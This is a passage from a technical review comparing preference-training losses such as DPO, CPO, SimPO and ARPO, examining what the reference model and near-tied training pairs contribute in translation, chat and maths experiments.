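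In full training, the range is narrower. Eight such GPUs have 640 GB in total, enough for 40 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, or about 36 billion at the 18 bytes needed with a reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that dropping the reference model saves 70–140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model and allows training of larger models on the same hardware. The upper figure is the size of the 16-bit weights. But full training of such a model takes 1,120 GB without a reference model, so the saving would make room for a model only an eighth larger. *Tulu 3* kept DPO at 70 billion parameters and stored the reference model's scores.

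Dropping the reference model saves more time as the model and dataset grow, but the saving remains a fixed share of the computation in each epoch. For Xu and colleagues' single epoch on about 22,000 pairs, with their 512-token limit, the reference model's forward passes would have taken at most 65 minutes on one GPU at 150 trillion operations per second. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 300,000 pairs with two 1,000-token sequences each, they would take about 156 GPU-hours, compared with 467 for full training of the policy. That is a substantial amount of computation, but a developer who stores the scores needs to run the passes only once.

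The case for a reference-free loss is strongest when training updates all the model's weights on newly generated responses, because neither stored scores nor adapter switching helps there. The reference model must then stay in memory or be reloaded for every batch. But generating the responses takes at least another 2N operations per token, so removing the reference model saves at most about a fifth of the total computation. The share of time saved is usually smaller, because a model generates text one token at a time and uses the GPU less efficiently than when it scores a finished response. A reference model that is updated during training also has to score responses repeatedly, but switching to a reference-free loss would give up those updates, which Yuan and colleagues cite as a way to reduce over-optimisation.

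Software support may matter as much as the hardware saving. Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer* takes no reference model and gives the NLL term a default weight of 1. It also runs SimPO if the user selects that loss and sets the weight to 0. However, *TRL* marks the CPO and ORPO trainers as experimental, but not the DPO trainer. For a fixed dataset, a developer can get most of CPO's memory saving by changing one setting in the DPO trainer, so the choice between the losses depends mainly on the quality of the trained model.

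## Experiments comparing training with and without a reference model

CPO drops DPO's reference model and adds an NLL term, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of the reference model. Comparing DPO with SimPO has the same problem, because SimPO drops the reference model and also changes how the loss treats length. Few experiments separate these changes, and in those that do, the reference model matters less than the headline scores suggest.

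### Translation with ALMA-13B

Xu and colleagues trained ALMA-13B-LoRA on their preference pairs for one epoch. They tested it in ten directions, between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Their main scores come from XCOMET and KIWI-XXL, the same two metrics without a human translation that had picked the chosen and rejected responses. In an appendix they also add the NLL term to DPO, so the parts of the loss can be compared one at a time:

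| Training | XCOMET, out of English | KIWI-XXL, out of English | XCOMET, into English | KIWI-XXL, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 92.76 | 82.66 | 86.74 | 81.50 |
| NLL term alone | 92.54 | 82.42 | 88.40 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 92.25 | 82.07 | 86.58 | 81.36 |
| DPO and NLL term | 93.53 | 84.74 | 89.05 | 82.42 |
| CPO | 94.05 | 85.74 | 89.11 | 82.43 |

DPO left the model slightly worse than before training, while CPO improved it. But most of the difference between them comes from the NLL term. In translation out of English, adding that term to DPO raised XCOMET by 1.28 points, and dropping the reference model as well added another 0.52. In translation into English, the NLL term accounts for 2.47 points of the 2.53-point difference.

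The NLL term needs to be combined with a pairwise loss, at least for translation from English, where training on the NLL term alone lowered both scores. For translation into English, the NLL term alone produced about 70% of CPO's improvement over the starting model, so much of what the model learned there came from imitating better translations.

CPO's remaining advantage over DPO with the NLL term is small but may be real. Xu and colleagues use a published calibration that converts score differences into expected agreement with human judges. It implies that judges would agree with a lead of 0.52 on XCOMET a little over 60% of the time, and with a lead of 1.00 on KIWI-XXL about 75% of the time. For translation into English, the two methods are practically tied.

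DPO's settings may also partly explain its poor result. Xu and colleagues kept β at the default of 0.1 and trained for one epoch of about 22,000 pairs in batches of 128, which gives only about 170 updates. Their experiment therefore shows that DPO with default settings failed on this data, but not that DPO fails at translation in general.

### Scoring with the metrics that chose the data

Since XCOMET and KIWI-XXL were used to rank the training data, CPO might have raised the model's scores on those metrics without improving its translations. Xu and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the preference pairs with one metric at a time. When translating from English, the model trained on KIWI-XXL rankings scored 93.97 on XCOMET, compared with 94.09 for the model trained on XCOMET rankings. The two metrics are closely related, however, so they may share biases.

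In translation out of English, metrics that compare the output with a human translation gave conflicting results. CPO raised the average BLEURT score from 75.02 to 76.04 but lowered BLEU from 31.87 to 27.03, whereas DPO lowered BLEU only to 30.87. Xu and colleagues argue that BLEU is a poor measure of strong systems because it penalises good translations that are worded differently from the human one.

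They also argue that metric bias cannot explain CPO's gains, because DPO and fine-tuning on the same data did not raise the scores. This does not follow, because a loss that trains the model more effectively on the metrics' preferences would also teach it more of their biases.

Human ratings give more direct evidence. Four bilingual speakers each scored the model's English translations of 100 Chinese sentences before and after CPO, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rose from 4.86 to 5.16. The raters preferred the CPO model's translation in 37.5% of the pairs and the starting model's in 22.2%, and scored the other 40.3% as ties. This suggests the improvement is not just an artefact of the metrics. But the raters saw no translations from DPO, with or without the NLL term, so we can't tell from their ratings whether removing the reference model helped.

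A later human evaluation was less favourable to the CPO-trained model. Agrawal and colleagues asked one professional linguist per language pair to rate 200 translations from each of five systems on a 0–100 scale. From Chinese into English, the CPO-trained ALMA model averaged 66.0 and GPT-4 79.1. From English into German, the averages were 85.0 and 88.0, and the differences between systems were not significant. The linguist flagged as many as a quarter of the Chinese source sentences as faulty, which may have hurt smaller models most.

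### Other translation models

Agrawal and colleagues repeated the key comparison on TowerInstruct-7B, another translation model, with 18,000 new pairs covering 18 directions. The table shows scores for translation out of English. COMET is a neural metric that uses a human translation, and chrF measures overlap in short character sequences.

| Training | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.32 | 52.25 |
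| NLL term alone | 84.26 | 53.29 |
| DPO | 84.64 | 49.90 |
| DPO and NLL term | 84.99 | 52.42 |
| CPO | 85.05 | 52.95 |

DPO with the NLL term, which uses a reference model, and CPO, which does not, again performed almost equally. For translation into English, their COMET scores were 83.16 and 83.14. Unlike in the ALMA experiment, DPO alone raised COMET, but it lowered chrF by more than two points. It also reduced the likelihood of both chosen and rejected translations during training, a case of likelihood displacement.

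Part of the drop in BLEU may have come from the ALMA preference data. When Agrawal and colleagues trained TowerInstruct-7B with CPO on that dataset, its translations became much longer and chrF fell to 49.87. GPT-4 wrote about 45% of the chosen translations in the dataset, and chosen translations were longer on average than rejected ones. When they trained on 6,000 pairs from each dataset, chrF was 51.02 with the ALMA data and 52.98 with their own, and XCOMET scores were nearly equal.

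The contrastive term could strengthen such a bias, because at the start of training it tends to give more weight than DPO does to pairs whose chosen translation is longer. Length may therefore have contributed to CPO's small lead over DPO with the NLL term, but neither group tested this.

In these experiments, the chosen translations were the best of several candidates from strong systems. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) consider the opposite case, in which the model already translates better than the chosen responses. Companies often have human corrections of an older system's output. These can be worse overall than a new model's translations but still correct particular faults, such as an overly formal style.

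The StalePO study trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 24,000 English–Hindi corrections and measured the share of test segments that passed seven quality checks by a language model. DPO lowered this share by 0.4 percentage points, which is within its run-to-run variation, and fine-tuning on the corrections raised it by 1.8. StalePO, the loss proposed in the study, raised it by 14.9. Professional translators, who checked 2,000 segments, found a gain of 13.8.

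StalePO relies more heavily on the reference model than DPO does. It tends to lower the likelihood of both responses in the pair, but the rejected one more. It adds a penalty if the model's own original translation becomes less likely than under the reference model, and another for changes in individual token probabilities. A version without the token-level penalty still gained 7.4 points, so the paper's claim that only the full combination works is too strong.

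Dhaipule and colleagues argue that CPO would be harmful on such data because its NLL term promotes inferior translations, but they did not run CPO. Their fine-tuning improved fluency by 12.1 points and worsened the use of required terminology by 3.3, which suggests that imitation did less harm than they imply. The experiment does show that imitating the chosen response captured only a small part of the available gain.

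### Chat benchmarks

In chat, reference-free losses both beat DPO and lose to it. Yuan and colleagues compared several losses on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using UltraFeedback. The "base" models had received only supervised fine-tuning on a public chat dataset, while the "instruct" models were the developers' own finished versions. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which adjust for the judge's preference for long answers:

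| Starting model | DPO | CPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6 | 13.1 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 35.1 | 34.9 | 38.4 | 36.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3 | 22.3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.9 | 38.1 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 49.5 |

Neither SimPO nor CPO uses a reference model, yet SimPO performed better than DPO in all four settings and CPO performed worse than DPO in all four. Their results must therefore depend on other features, such as SimPO's length normalisation and target margin or CPO's NLL term.

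CPO beat DPO in three comparisons that don't correct for length. Its raw AlpacaEval win rate was 39.9% on Mistral instruct, compared with DPO's 31.4%, and 24.6% on Llama 3 base, compared with 21.9%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Mistral instruct scored 21.0% after CPO and 15.4% after DPO. Meng and colleagues found that CPO produces much longer responses than SimPO, which suggests that length explains some of CPO's advantage. Length doesn't fully explain the results, since on Llama 3 base CPO scored only 12.2% on Arena-Hard and DPO scored 23.0%.

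SimPO's advantage in chat does not carry over to general ability. Yuan and colleagues also tested the models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. DPO's average was 0.5 to 1.9 points higher than SimPO's in three of the four settings. On school maths problems, Llama 3 base scored 54.7% after DPO and 50.4% after SimPO.

### What HyPO's lead depends on

HyPO, which replaces negative reference margins with zero, had the highest win rate in every row of the table. But that version also included the SimPO-trained reference model and the extra margin, which Yuan and colleagues removed separately:

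| Version of HyPO | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 34.7 | 49.5 |
| Without the extra margin | 33.2 | 47.4 |
| With an ordinary reference model | 29.3 | 45.3 |
| SimPO, for comparison | 30.7 | 46.0 |

With an ordinary reference model, HyPO's length-controlled win rates drop slightly below SimPO's, though its raw win rates stay higher. The full version's lead over SimPO on the length-controlled measure therefore depends on a reference model trained with SimPO. For each pair with a positive reference margin, HyPO trains the new policy to improve on that margin, so the policy benefits from an earlier round of preference training.

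The cleanest test of clipping is the run that used the same starting model, reference model and settings as DPO, with no extra margin. On Llama 3 base, clipping alone raised the length-controlled win rate from 24.3% to 28.8%. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred HyPO's answers 55.9% of the time. This was also the run in which clipping put more held-out pairs in the right order. These results support the idea that premature satisfaction, or at least the weaker gradient on pairs with negative reference margins, somewhat lowers DPO's performance.

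HyPO keeps the offset on pairs where the reference model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, so the run removes the reference model only partly. Yuan and colleagues' main comparison has no run with the contrastive term alone, which would have shown the effect of removing the offset from every pair.

### The NLL term in chat

Adding an NLL term mostly does not help DPO in chat, as one might expect it to if the term caused most of CPO's gain in translation. Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback using DPO with and without an NLL term on the chosen response. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the NLL term in ORPO, which, like CPO, combines it with a reference-free comparison.

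| Source | Starting model | Pairwise loss | Win rate without NLL term | Win rate with NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, base | DPO | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| Im and colleagues | Mistral 7B, instruct | DPO | 23.7 | 20.1 |
| Im and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | DPO | 21.7 | 4.1 |
| Im and colleagues | OLMo 7B, fine-tuned | DPO | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | ORPO | 24.1 | 13.4 |

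All win rates are length-controlled and measured on AlpacaEval 2. Yuan and colleagues obtained their small improvement after trying five weights for the NLL term and choosing the best, 0.03. They report that at a weight of 0.5 the term was about as large as the initial DPO loss. Its unweighted value was therefore about 1.4, which implies that they averaged it over tokens. For a 300-token response with β = 0.01 and a weight of 0.03, the loss initially pushes the chosen response's probability up only about 2% more strongly than it pushes the rejected response's down. On a tied pair, CPO as originally written, with β = 0.1 and a sum over tokens, pushes the chosen response's probability up 21 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected response's down.

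Im and colleagues' results suggest that an overly strong NLL term can outweigh the comparison between chosen and rejected responses. On UltraFeedback pairs, they measured how often average log-likelihood, relative to the reference model, rose more or fell less for the chosen response than for the rejected one. For Llama 3.1, this was 74.7% after DPO but 37.7% after DPO with the NLL term, which is well below chance. Training with the NLL term had therefore raised the likelihood of the rejected response relative to the chosen one on most pairs, which can happen when the gradients for the two responses point in similar directions.

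The quality of the chosen responses may also matter. Llama 3.1 instruct probably writes better answers than many of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, which dates from 2023, so imitating them could make the model worse. This cannot explain why OLMo, a much weaker model, also deteriorated.

Gorbatovski and colleagues had already fine-tuned ORPO's starting model on the same chosen responses, so the model had little left to learn from the NLL term. ORPO's original procedure saves computation by training in a single stage, but it reached only 14.8%. Moving the fine-tuning into a separate stage and dropping the NLL term raised this to 24.1%, close to the 23.4% that DPO reached from the same fine-tuned model.

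### Choice and strength of the reference model

DPO may perform poorly because of the particular reference model it uses, rather than because it uses one at all. In Yuan and colleagues' HyPO runs, replacing an ordinary reference model with the SimPO-trained one raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.4 points on Llama 3 base and 4.2 on Llama 3 instruct. The loss and the policy's starting point stayed the same, so this is a fairly direct test of the reference model's effect. But the stronger reference model had been trained on preference data, and the gain may come more from that extra training than from comparing the policy with a better model. The ablation doesn't include ordinary DPO with the same reference model, so it doesn't show whether clipping still matters when the reference is strong.

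Results were similar for TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. It beat ordinary DPO in all four settings. It also slightly outperformed SimPO on both Llama models but trailed it on both Mistral models. So on Llama, most of SimPO's advantage over DPO was specific to DPO with a fixed reference model.

Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned TowerInstruct-7B on the chosen translations before DPO and used the result as the new reference model. For translation out of English, this raised DPO's COMET score from 84.64 to 84.85 and brought chrF back up from 49.90 to 53.27. The policy also started from the fine-tuned model, so the effect of the new reference model cannot be separated from that of the new starting point. Yang and colleagues' experiment with deliberately damaged models has the same problem.

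### Comparisons with equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues made the most careful attempt to compare the losses on equal terms. They used the same fine-tuned starting model for each loss, dropped ORPO's NLL term, and added a scale β like DPO's. For most losses, they tried at least six values of β and three or four learning rates. Their search for SimPO on Llama 3.1 8B was narrower, with one learning rate taken from earlier work.

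The summarisation test used Llama 3.2 3B on TL;DR, with GPT-4o as judge. The maths columns show accuracy averaged over six benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Loss | Reference model | Summarisation win rate | Maths, 7B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 35.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Yes | 91.2 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Yes | 91.4 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | No | 91.6 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
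| ORPO without the NLL term | No | 90.2 | 29.7 | 32.8 |

The differences in summarisation are within sampling error, since each figure is based on 500 summaries. In maths, SimPO scored 1.3 points below DPO at both sizes, but ORPO, which also used no reference model, matched DPO at the larger size. Every loss improved on fine-tuning, and these gains were much larger than the differences between the losses.

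The chat results show no consistent winner either. ORPO did best overall on Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate and SimPO the highest Arena-Hard score. Whether a loss compares the two responses or scores each one separately mattered more. On Mistral 7B, every loss of the first kind beat every loss of the second on all three measures. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that scoring responses separately wastes some of the model's capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together.

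The best values of β help to explain why tuned losses perform so similarly. For DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the best value was 0.003. A reference margin of −47 nats is about one standard deviation from zero in Yang and colleagues' data. For a pair with that margin, the contrastive weight would start at 0.99 and DPO's at 0.50 if β were 0.1. At β = 0.003, the two weights start at 0.54 and 0.50, so the reference margin hardly changes the pair's weight.

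SimPO's best β on the same model was 1, which multiplies the total log-likelihood of a 300-token response by 0.0033, almost the same scale as DPO's. If 300 tokens is a typical length, the two tuned losses differ mainly in SimPO's length normalisation and target margin, so we can learn little about the effect of the reference model by comparing them.

This also casts doubt on DPO's scores in less thorough comparisons. Yuan and colleagues tried only 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO's β. Their DPO run on Llama 3 base with a 24.3% win rate appears to have used 0.01, and a smaller value might have done better. CPO had the same two choices, and they did not vary the weight of its NLL term, even though chat performance is evidently sensitive to that weight. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not include CPO, so its weak chat scores come from comparisons in which it received little tuning.

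Tuned β values also depend on the task. DPO's best β was 0.05 for summarisation and 0.1 for maths with the 7B Qwen model, more than 30 times its best value for chat on Llama 3.1 8B. At these values, a large reference margin can matter again.

The comparison also depends on how much fine-tuning the starting model has had. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of a chat dataset before applying each loss. With 1–5% of the data, or roughly 2,000 to 10,000 examples, DPO and IPO generally did better than the reference-free losses. With 10%, all the losses reached at least 95% of their full-data performance. The settings came from models fine-tuned on all the data, so the reference-free losses may just have needed different settings on the weaker models.

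### Which loss suits which setting

For translation, CPO is a reasonable default when the chosen responses improve on the model's own output, because DPO needs the NLL term to compete, and the reference model then uses extra compute and memory for little or no benefit. If the model already translates better than the chosen responses, the evidence favours keeping a reference model and protecting the model's own output. Among reference-free losses for chat, SimPO has stronger evidence than CPO, especially when the responses differ in length. DPO remains competitive in chat if the search over β includes values well below 0.1, and it is the safer choice after only light fine-tuning. For maths, the tuned results give no reason to prefer a reference-free loss except its lower compute and memory use.

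## Experiments on whether near-tied pairs help or harm

The comparisons so far varied the loss and kept the training pairs fixed. Other experiments vary the pairs to test whether near ties are worth training on. Their results conflict, partly because researchers define "near-tied" differently. In translation, a model learned more from good rejected responses than from bad ones, but in chat, DPO did worse when trained on pairs with small differences in quality.

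### Damaged translations

Xu and colleagues tested whether CPO needs good rejected translations. They kept each chosen translation and replaced the rejected one with a damaged copy of the chosen text, deleting words with a probability of 15% and swapping neighbouring words with a probability of 30%. The first row of the table shows their earlier run on the chosen translations alone:

| Rejected translation | KIWI-XXL, out of English | XCOMET, out of English | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English |
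|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (NLL term alone) | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| Damaged copy | 83.13 | 92.80 | 82.18 | 88.23 |
| Natural | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

The natural translations gave better results than the damaged copies on every measure. With damaged copies, CPO did little better than imitation, and it scored slightly worse than imitation on XCOMET when translating into English.

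The natural pairs were closer in judged quality, but the damaged pairs were probably closer in wording, since each damaged copy keeps most of the chosen translation's words. The result is therefore evidence for using pairs that are nearly tied in quality, but not for using pairs with nearly identical text.

Damaging a translation also makes it unlike anything the model would write, which matters more for CPO than for DPO. If eight errors each lowered the log-probability by 5 nats, the damaged copy would be 40 nats below the chosen translation. With β = 0.1, CPO's contrastive weight would start at 0.02, so almost all of the training signal would come from the NLL term. DPO's weight would start at 0.50 on the same pair. Xu and colleagues did not run DPO on the damaged pairs, so part of the gap may come from the missing reference model rather than the quality of the rejected text.

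A later experiment, in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues, 2024), avoids this problem by taking both responses from the model itself. They sampled 50 translations of each sentence from ALMA-13B-LoRA, ranked them with a metric, and built nine datasets that varied the quality of the chosen and rejected translations. CPO worked best when the rejected translations were of moderate quality, and it did worse when the quality gap between chosen and rejected translations was too wide. This is better evidence that rejected responses should be reasonably good, though a moderate gap is still wider than a near tie.

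### Small rating gaps in chat data

The main evidence against near ties comes from Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They define a near tie as a pair of responses to which a language model gave similar quality scores. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than one point. They divided the dataset into three groups by rating gap, sampled 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama 3 8B on each sample with DPO. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gap shrank.

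Pang and colleagues suggest that small differences between similar responses make the gradient unstable and cause likelihood displacement. Their training curves instead show that the loss fell more slowly and the implicit rewards separated less on small-gap pairs. Noisy labels would produce the same pattern, because a model can learn little from labels that are close to random.

Two responses with a small rating gap may not be similar. Pang and colleagues also measured the distance between the two responses' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their meaning, and found that it tended to be larger when the rating gap was smaller. They blame the embedding model, but two answers can easily get the same score for different reasons, and explanations based on shared wording would not apply to such pairs.

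Their remedy, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the largest rating gap to the smallest and applies DPO to those with a gap of at least 0.5. It then trains on only the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs, using CPO's NLL term averaged over tokens. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama 3 8B. The judge was GPT-4.1, so the figures are not comparable with those in earlier tables.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
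|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| DPO and NLL term | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| CPO | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.0 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

MixDPO's success at the lowest threshold suggests that a model can learn something useful from small-gap pairs by imitation. However, adding the NLL term to every pair cut DPO's length-controlled win rate by more than half, so MixDPO's result does not show that the term helps in general. With the NLL term included, removing the reference model made no difference to that win rate, but the CPO model used for this comparison came from an earlier study with its own settings.

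Raising the threshold to 1.5 moved about half of the dataset from DPO to imitation, and the length-controlled win rate fell back to the starting model's. One explanation is that the model learns something useful from DPO on pairs with gaps between 0.5 and 1.5. Another is that too much imitation at the end of training undoes the gains from DPO. The chosen responses are poor examples to imitate, since fine-tuning on all of them gave a length-controlled win rate of only 0.3%. Dropping the same pairs at each threshold, instead of imitating them, would distinguish between these explanations.

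The gain also depends on the benchmark and on how the pairs are selected. On Arena-Hard, the Llama model trained with MixDPO scored 16.6%, below DPO's 20.4%. When Pang and colleagues swapped the tenth of the data with the smallest gaps for the next tenth, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. Selecting pairs by embedding distance gave 8.8%, and selecting them by a reward model's scores gave 7.1%, both below plain DPO. A method that helps with pairs that are near-tied by one measure may therefore fail when a different measure is used.

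In a smaller test, they trained with DPO on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had identical ratings, once with highly rated responses and once with poorly rated ones. Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% with the highly rated pairs and 2.9% with the poorly rated ones, while Mistral 7B's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% and 3.3%. These small effects in both directions do not suggest that exact ties in rating generally destabilise training.

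### Over-rejection in translation

In translation, the chosen and rejected responses often share most of their wording. Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) trained *X-ALMA*, a translation model for 50 languages, and argue that near-identical pairs cause what they call over-rejection. A pairwise loss lowers the likelihood of the whole rejected translation, including the parts it shares with the chosen one, so the model moves away from the style of good translations as well as from the mistakes.

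This is close to the earlier account of shared tokens and likelihood displacement. Xu, Murray and colleagues also argue that similar responses have nearly equal rewards, so the loss approaches a constant, −log σ(0), which makes the responses hard to tell apart. This argument is weaker because training depends on the slope of the loss, which is not small at that point. DPO normally starts there on every pair.

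Their solution, adaptive-rejection preference optimisation (ARPO), multiplies the rejected response's term in CPO by a factor τ between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ(β log πθ(yw | x) − τβ log πθ(yl | x)) − log πθ(yw | x)

τ = min(exp(η · |aw − al|) − 1, 1)

Here aw and al are the average log-likelihoods per token, as in SimPO, and η is 1.5. The factor is 0 when the averages are equal. When they differ by 0.46 nats per token, it reaches 1, which restores CPO.

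Suppose the chosen and rejected translations each have 30 tokens, with log-likelihoods of −30 and −33. Their per-token averages differ by 0.1, so τ is 0.16. With β = 0.1, CPO would push the rejected translation down with a strength of 0.043. If we treat τ as a constant when computing the gradient, ARPO reduces this to 0.015. It also raises the contrastive term's pull on the chosen translation from 0.043 to 0.092, because shrinking the rejected term lowers the sigmoid's argument. With the NLL term included, the pull on the chosen translation is about 73 times the push on the rejected one, compared with 24 times under CPO.

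ARPO therefore treats a pair as near-tied when the policy gives both translations similar average likelihoods, although it was motivated by pairs with similar wording. Two quite different translations with equal averages get the same protection as two that differ only by a comma. If the software also differentiates τ, training can lower the loss by moving the two averages apart, which increases τ, even when the rejected translation has the higher average.

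Xu, Murray and colleagues compared several losses on translation between English and six languages: Chinese, Estonian, Finnish, Georgian, Japanese and Korean. These are the results out of English:

| Training | BLEU | COMET | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only (starting model) | 26.5 | 90.1 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 | 51.1 |
| DPO and NLL term | 23.5 | 90.2 | 80.0 |
| SimPO | 0.0 | 16.7 | 1.5 |
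| SimPO and NLL term | 23.3 | 89.7 | 78.7 |
| CPO | 22.2 | 90.2 | 79.9 |
| ARPO | 27.8 | 90.6 | 81.3 |

DPO without the NLL term ruined the model, even though DPO uses a reference model. With the term, DPO and CPO again performed almost equally on the neural metrics, and both lost several points of BLEU. SimPO's collapse may be partly due to its settings. Xu, Murray and colleagues report using β = 0.1 for all experiments, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend at least 2. Without a target margin, SimPO's gradient weight at β = 0.1 would fall to 0.1 only when the two responses' average log-probabilities differed by 22 nats per token, so training would hardly ever stop widening the gap between them.

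ARPO was the only loss in the table that improved on the starting model on all three metrics. Much of the gain may come from imitation, because ARPO's NLL term dominates on near ties, and the comparison doesn't include a run with that term alone.

Another possible explanation for over-rejection is how the pairs were built. The rejected translation was always the model's own, and the chosen one was either a human translation or GPT-4o's revision of the model's output. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on ALMA-13B-LoRA, always using the human translation as the chosen response. For translation out of English, CPO lowered XCOMET from 91.91 to 86.97 and chrF from 49.49 to 39.81. Fine-tuning on the same human translations raised both scores slightly, so the drop came from comparing them with the rejected translations.

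Human and machine translations differ consistently in style. If the human translation is always the chosen one, a model can widen every margin by making machine-like text less likely, whether or not the translations in each pair are similar. In a separate test, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues chose among translations from three sources by metric score, and CPO lowered chrF to 47.69. When they removed the human translations from the candidates, chrF was 50.67, above the starting model's.

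This suggests that at least some of the stylistic drift attributed to near-identical wording comes from a fixed difference between sources. Training one model on GPT-4o's revisions, which are probably closest to the rejected text, and another on the human translations would help separate the two causes.

### Removing pairs tied under the reference model

Chen, Chen and colleagues, who developed ComPO, define near ties by likelihood, as pairs whose reference margin is within 3 nats of zero. DPO and the contrastive term are nearly the same on these pairs.

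They trained four models with DPO on all of UltraFeedback and again without these pairs. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 hardly changed:

| Starting model | DPO, all pairs | DPO, near ties removed | Near ties removed, then used for ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 9.7 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 24.1 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 32.6 | 32.9 | 35.8 |

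The effect may be small because few pairs were removed. If reference margins are roughly normal around zero, with the standard deviation of about 47 nats that Yang and colleagues measured, only about 5% of pairs have margins within 3 nats of zero. Removing so few pairs might make no noticeable difference even if they were quite harmful.

ComPO then improved all four models using only 100 of the removed pairs. Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that near ties contain useful information. However, they did not run ComPO on 100 pairs with large margins, so the gain may come from the method rather than the pairs. ComPO also helped a Mistral model already trained with DPO on all the pairs, raising its win rate from 24.1% to 27.0%.

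### Selecting and weighting pairs

Several methods select or weight pairs by margin, before or during training. *RS-DPO*, as *CRPO* (2025) describes it, keeps only pairs whose reward difference exceeds a threshold. In *GapPO*, Chang, Sun and colleagues keep every pair but weight it by the difference in quality scores, so a pair rated 4.8 and 1.2 gets 12 times the weight of one rated 3.2 and 2.9. On UltraFeedback, they report better results than SimPO, CPO and IPO with three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

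Chang and colleagues write that existing methods give every pair equal gradient weight. DPO does this only at the first training step, but they are right that the usual weights ignore the size of the quality gap between responses. They evaluate their method, GapPO, mainly by how accurately the model ranks pairs. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that ranking accuracy can improve while the quality of a model's own responses falls, so GapPO's results don't show whether small-gap pairs harm generation.

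Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) select pairs by difficulty in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They train six models with DPO on random halves of the data and score each pair by its average loss under the three models that did not see it. The DPO loss depends only on the relative margin, so this ranks pairs by how far the label agrees with what a model learns from other pairs. A pair with a relative margin of zero falls in the middle of the possible range. The hardest pairs are those on which the models moved against the label.

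Selective DPO drops the hardest half of UltraFeedback and trains on the rest. This raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as presenting them in order of difficulty, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

To check whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, and they conclude that label errors are not the main cause. The test rules out labels that are mostly backwards, but not labels that are close to random, because reversing random labels leaves them random.

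They argue instead that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. With Qwen2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep grew from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. This fits their explanation, because random labels alone would not obviously lead larger models to benefit from more of the pairs.

Selection by agreement can also strengthen a bias present in most of the dataset. If a model learns from most pairs that longer answers are better, pairs that favour a short answer will have a high loss and drop out. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer responses. When Pang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B, its raw win rate was 30.4%, compared with DPO's 16.8%, but its length-controlled rate was slightly lower than DPO's.

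SAGE, the selection method of Wu, Cai and colleagues, does nearly the opposite by favouring pairs that the current policy confidently gets wrong. On eight maths benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 37.3% accuracy over five runs with SAGE and 36.1% with all the pairs. In single runs, three larger models gained 1.0 to 2.4 points. Simply choosing the pairs with the highest current loss gave 36.3%, compared with 35.4% for a random subset of the same size.

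The reliability of the labels may explain why high-loss pairs helped in maths and hurt in chat. Wu, Cai and colleagues label solutions by their final answers, so when the model confidently ranks a pair against its label, the model is usually wrong. In UltraFeedback, the label itself may be questionable in such cases. The two studies also measure difficulty differently. Gao and colleagues use models that have finished training on other pairs, while SAGE rescores pairs as the policy changes.

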